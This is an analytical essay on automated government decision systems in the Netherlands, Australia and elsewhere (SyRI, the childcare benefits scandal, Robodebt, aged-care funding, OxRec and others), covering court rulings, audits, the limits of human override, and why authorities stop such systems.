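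Civil rights groups, joined by a trade union, successfully challenged the legislation behind SyRI, a government system for detecting fraud, in The Hague District Court's *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), usually called the SyRI judgment. The court tested the legislation against the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some interference with that right, and it didn't require the state to prove beforehand that SyRI worked. But it held that the legislation failed to strike a fair balance, mainly because nobody outside could check the system.

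The state had kept SyRI's risk model secret so that people couldn't adapt their behaviour to it. The judges therefore couldn't verify even the state's claim that SyRI used a simple decision tree, nor could they tell whether it singled out people with low incomes or an immigrant background. They found that the risk of discrimination was real and that the law gave no way to see whether anyone had dealt with it, but they didn't find that SyRI had discriminated.

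The analysts' check wasn't enough to justify the system, because neither the public nor the people affected could learn how the analysts made the final selection. The law didn't require anyone to tell people about risk reports on them. Each authority judged only whether its own data was necessary, and no independent body reviewed a whole project beforehand. An advisory group did look at projects, but its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The state had carried out a data protection assessment for the legislation, but not for any of the five projects that followed.

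SyRI is therefore a clear case of a fault in the law that no reviewer could have fixed. An analyst with plenty of time and full authority could have removed a false hit, but couldn't have given people a way to answer an accusation they didn't know about. The court suggested that other legal safeguards might compensate for some secrecy. An obvious one would be an independent body with access to the model.

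The judgment also matters for agencies that say their scores only select cases. The Hague District Court held that a risk report significantly affects someone's private life even if no investigation follows. It didn't decide whether SyRI broke the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions, and the ruling gives no indication of how often SyRI was wrong. The court declared the SyRI provisions not binding on the winning organisations and the people they represented, but didn't order the state to publish the model.

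### When suspicion becomes a debt

In 2012 the Dutch tax authority told Chermaine Leysner to repay childcare allowance going back to 2008, according to Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022). The authority used a self-learning algorithm to build risk profiles of families, with dual nationality and low income counted as signs of risk. It penalised families on mere suspicion of fraud. Tens of thousands of families, many of them on low incomes or from ethnic minorities, fell into poverty.

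The Dutch data protection authority found the tax office's approach, including its algorithms, unlawful and discriminatory. *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (Dutch News, 2024) reports that the scandal brought down the government in 2021, but that two years later the regulator still thought "very little has changed" in how the state used algorithms.

The algorithm went into use in 2013, a year after Leysner's letter, so it didn't cause that first demand. The authority was already willing to reclaim years of allowance, and the algorithm then helped determine which families would suffer. An equality check should have caught the use of nationality, but the penalties needed a separate rule requiring officials to have evidence of fraud before they act. If suspicion is enough for a penalty, a reviewer can correctly confirm that a family looks suspicious without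 finding out whether it did anything wrong.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, had a similar fault. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study published with the foundation Carnegie UK, describes how data matching wrongly identified thousands of people as having been overpaid benefits. The burden of proof fell on them rather than on the state. The American state of Michigan did much the same with a system called MiDAS, and in both places the consequences included bankruptcy, illness and family breakdown.

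Reversing the burden of proof turns an uncertain match into a debt whenever somebody can't find an old document or doesn't reply. In the invented welfare agency, the woman who had been in hospital would lose her money unless she produced the letter. Even a conscientious officer who weighed the evidence in her file would have to count the missing letter against her.

Robodebt continued for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges, partly because officials gave false information to the people checking it. Australia's anti-corruption watchdog found that one former official had intentionally misled another department during the preparation of a cabinet submission in 2015. It found that a second had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, during an inquiry in 2017. The watchdog called both acts corrupt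 but didn't refer them for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*. An auditor who relies on an agency's answers without looking at its records can be misled in the same way.

The government later held a royal commission (a public inquiry) into Robodebt. Its recommendations included more transparency about automated decisions. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that in October 2026 the Ombudsman found that the health department, which runs a newer system, had not carried out these recommendations.

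### Officials who couldn't change the result

That newer system determines how much help older Australians get at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, which combines 11 tests covering areas such as physical and cognitive needs. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, worth from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year. An error of one level can change a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*.

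According to internal emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), an official called an assessment delegate formally sets the level but must follow the method the rules prescribe. A Senate inquiry heard that the government decided before its 2024–25 budget to remove the power to override the algorithm. The change took effect in November 2025. One senator asked what the assessors were for, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

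The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his findings on 26 October 2026. He judged the system by the standards of good administration, which overlap with human rights law but are not identical to it. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors couldn't change a result even when they thought it clinically inappropriate. The public had no meaningful explanation of how the algorithm turned answers into a funding level, and the consultations the department cited had concerned earlier versions. UA.News adds that the department hadn't checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications.

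The government deliberately withheld authority, one of the five conditions that let an official decide otherwise, from assessors. It wanted consistency, which is a real benefit when thousands of assessors might otherwise give similar people different amounts. But developers set the levels using experts' estimates of need, and the government has published no evidence comparing the results with the care people turned out to need. The results could therefore be consistently too low. The department could let assessors depart from the result if they give brief reasons, and keep much of the consistency by checking whether some do so far more often than others.

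The government had already planned a more limited remedy, which it expects will let assessors refer exceptional cases to the department from January 2027. Anderson doubts that this is enough and wants the law to let assessors correct mistakes themselves, one of ten recommendations listed in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. Ministers replied that an independent review would report in the first half of 2027. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in November a Senate committee also called for an override.

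Another Australian system ended jobseekers' benefits without letting officials use the discretion the law gave them. Jobseekers must complete set activities to keep their benefits. Officials used to have to cut the payments of people who persistently failed to comply, but in 2022 parliament gave them more discretion. Nobody updated the largely automated system to include a step for using that discretion, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. Wong and Mitchell's *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled* reports that the system ended the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024.

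In November 2024, more than two years after the law changed, employment department staff told the Ombudsman about possibly unlawful payment cancellations, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. An auditor could have discovered that people were not making the decisions, as the statute alone would have suggested, by entering a case in which an official ought to have a choice and checking whether the software waited for the official's decision. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* sets out plans to remove automation where the law requires it and to consider matters such as the risk of homelessness before cutting a payment.

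Dutch judges had full authority to disagree with OxRec, an algorithm that the probation service uses to estimate whether someone will reoffend, but they lacked information about its errors. In February 2026, the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) reported in *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) that somebody had swapped formulas in the software, so it had never predicted the risk accurately. It calculated that the risk was wrong in about a quarter of the probation service's recommendations.

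NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) reports that the service uses OxRec about 44,000 times a year to advise judges and prosecutors. If a quarter of those results were wrong, that would be roughly 11,000 a year. A judge might notice an odd score but can't discover swapped formulas by studying a defendant's file. The developers could have found the error before anyone used the system, by running it on cases whose correct scores they had already worked out.

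### Nine Dutch algorithms, and what happened next

In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, drew up a list of basic requirements for government algorithms because the government had none. It then applied the list to nine algorithms in use, chosen for their effect on people, their risk and their variety. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three met every requirement and six didn't.

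The police had never checked for bias in their Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which forecast where and when crime was likely. The office responsible for identity documents couldn't verify whether a supplier's software judged passport photographs correctly, and errors could disadvantage some groups. Migration officials had outsourced an algorithm without agreeing who was responsible for what. Three organisations that pay benefits or business support had weak control over their IT. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which of their staff had access to their algorithm and its data.

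A system's degree of automation did not reliably predict whether it passed. The driver testing office's algorithm, which partly automates decisions about whether people are medically fit to drive, met all the requirements. CAS failed, although it made no decisions about individuals. The housing benefit algorithm failed because of its IT controls, although it divided the work sensibly, with software paying out on applications that clearly meet the conditions and an official examining the rest.

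These findings are about how risks were controlled, so they don't prove that anyone was harmed. The identity office, for example, may have had fair software but no way of knowing whether it was fair. The audit was useful because it found such gaps before a victim had to discover them.

The Netherlands Court of Audit had less power to correct the failings it found. The minister responsible for digital government acted at once, but *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the response of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". The police went on using the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) until December 2025, more than three and a half years later. According to NL Times' *Dutch police discontinue controversial crime-predicting algorithm CAS*, they dropped it because they had never set clear goals or measures of success and so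 couldn't tell whether it was useful. The Algorithm Register's entry, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, attributes the decision to one of the force's own evaluations.

A later round covered iTrechter, a police system that applies profiles to data from sensors such as number-plate cameras. In its answers to parliament, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the Netherlands Court of Audit credited the police with justifying the characteristics in their profiles and having a prosecutor review the justifications. But the police had done no data protection assessment and had taken no measures against indirect discrimination. For about half of the profiles examined, they hadn't explicitly justified why they needed the personal data. The Court had criticised the police for a similar gap in CAS four years earlier.

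### Trials that a system could fail

Testing before regular use worked as intended for Smart Check, the welfare model that Amsterdam abandoned after trying it on real applications. If the city had stopped testing once developers corrected the early bias against migrants, it could have announced that the problem was fixed. The trial was more useful than the earlier testing because it used new applications and compared the model with the caseworkers it was meant to help. The model did no better than the caseworkers, so Amsterdam did not have to settle the difficult question of how much disparity between groups is tolerable. Under the test of necessity, a system that finds no more than existing staff do has no benefit to weigh against its false flags.

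Similarly, the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited an independent outside review during its trial of PRECOBS, a predictive policing system. The review informed the state's decision not to adopt the system. Redden and colleagues recommend this practice to other governments.

### Where a careful official could have helped

The cases differ in what a conscientious official could have corrected and in who discovered the fault.

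| System | Could a careful official have put a wrong result right? | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|
| SyRI | Partly: analysts could remove a false hit, but people still couldn't challenge the model | Civil rights groups sued |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Not while suspicion was enough for a penalty | Revelations in 2019 and a parliamentary inquiry |
| Robodebt | Only if the person could supply proof | Reviews, press reports and legal challenges |
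| Australian aged care | No, because the rules forbade it | Complaints and an Ombudsman's investigation |
| Australian jobseekers' payments | No, because the software skipped the official | Department staff reported it to the Ombudsman |
| OxRec | Hardly, because the error didn't show in a single file | An inspectorate recalculated the results |
| Smart Check | Perhaps, but the model added nothing to caseworkers' own judgment | The city's own trial |

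Letting staff override the system's result would help most in aged care, where assessors have already met the person and may know why the result is wrong. Adding reviewers to Robodebt or the childcare scheme without changing the rules would mainly have spread the blame among more people.

### What usually stops a system

Redden and colleagues looked for government systems that authorities had paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. They found 61 and recorded the factors behind each decision. Most decisions had more than one factor.

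| Factor | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical investigation by the media | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |

Courts played a smaller part than these figures suggest, because nine of the 19 cases of "legal action" were city council votes to ban facial recognition or predictive policing. That leaves at most ten lawsuits and formal complaints. Inspectors general, privacy commissioners and parliamentary committees conducted most of the reviews. The reviewers also included one audit office, in Poland.

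The study does not identify impact assessment as a factor in stopping systems. Few governments required one when the researchers collected their cases in 2020, and a project cancelled early because of an assessment would have left little public trace. Still, the study provides no evidence that assessments alone stop systems.

Authorities also tended to act late. Eighteen of the 61 cases were bans or moratoriums that mostly seem to have come before any use. Of the other 43 systems, 31 were already in use when authorities stopped them, nine had been through a pilot, and only three were still in development. Critical media coverage played a part in 17 of those 31 cancellations, and a government review or legal challenge in 18.

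Governments therefore most often abandon a system when officials doubt its usefulness and face outside pressure. Officials may find it easier to admit that a system doesn't work than that it violated people's rights, so the reason they give isn't always the whole reason. Auditors should measure a system's benefits as well as its errors. The police could ignore a finding that they hadn't checked CAS for bias, but they had no good answer when they asked themselves what it achieved.

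Stopping a system isn't always an improvement. The Netherlands Court of Audit noted that when the Dutch Social Insurance Bank switched off an algorithm for assessing applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

### The systems nobody hears about

All these cases became known because they drew public attention, so they can't show how often government systems fail. Redden and colleagues found the 61 cancellations by asking experts and searching public sources, including news reports, so they were less likely to find systems that agencies dropped without any coverage. Their list may therefore also overstate the media's role in cancellations.

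Court cases are just as unusual. SyRI and a British tool for sorting visa applications are well documented because people sued over them, but *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making* (Popescu Ljungholm, 2026) points out that most systems leave no comparable record. The Court of Audit found that six of the nine algorithms it examined failed, but that isn't a failure rate for the Dutch government, since the auditors deliberately chose algorithms with a high risk or a large effect on people.

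For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems, 167 of them still experiments. The organisations hadn't assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, and only 5% were in the public register. The organisations described most of their systems as posing minimal risk. In *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), the Court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, warned that they have an incentive to do so because minimal-risk systems have fewer requirements to meet.

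Many of these systems probably work well. Irrgang thinks that plenty of them carry little risk and already make government more efficient, and such successes rarely make the news. But a lack of reported problems is weak evidence that a system works. OxRec gave wrong results to courts that had no way to notice, and for two years the Australian jobseekers' system did not reflect a change in the law.

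To estimate how common such failures are, an audit office would have to examine randomly chosen systems as well as those it already suspects. If it drew 40 at random from a large, complete list and found serious faults in four, it could estimate the failure rate at about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 24%. It would do better to sample systems that affect people's income or liberty separately, because a single rate that included harmless office tools could obscure the failures that matter most. An office could not have drawn these samples from the Dutch public register in 2024, because 95% of the systems were missing from it.
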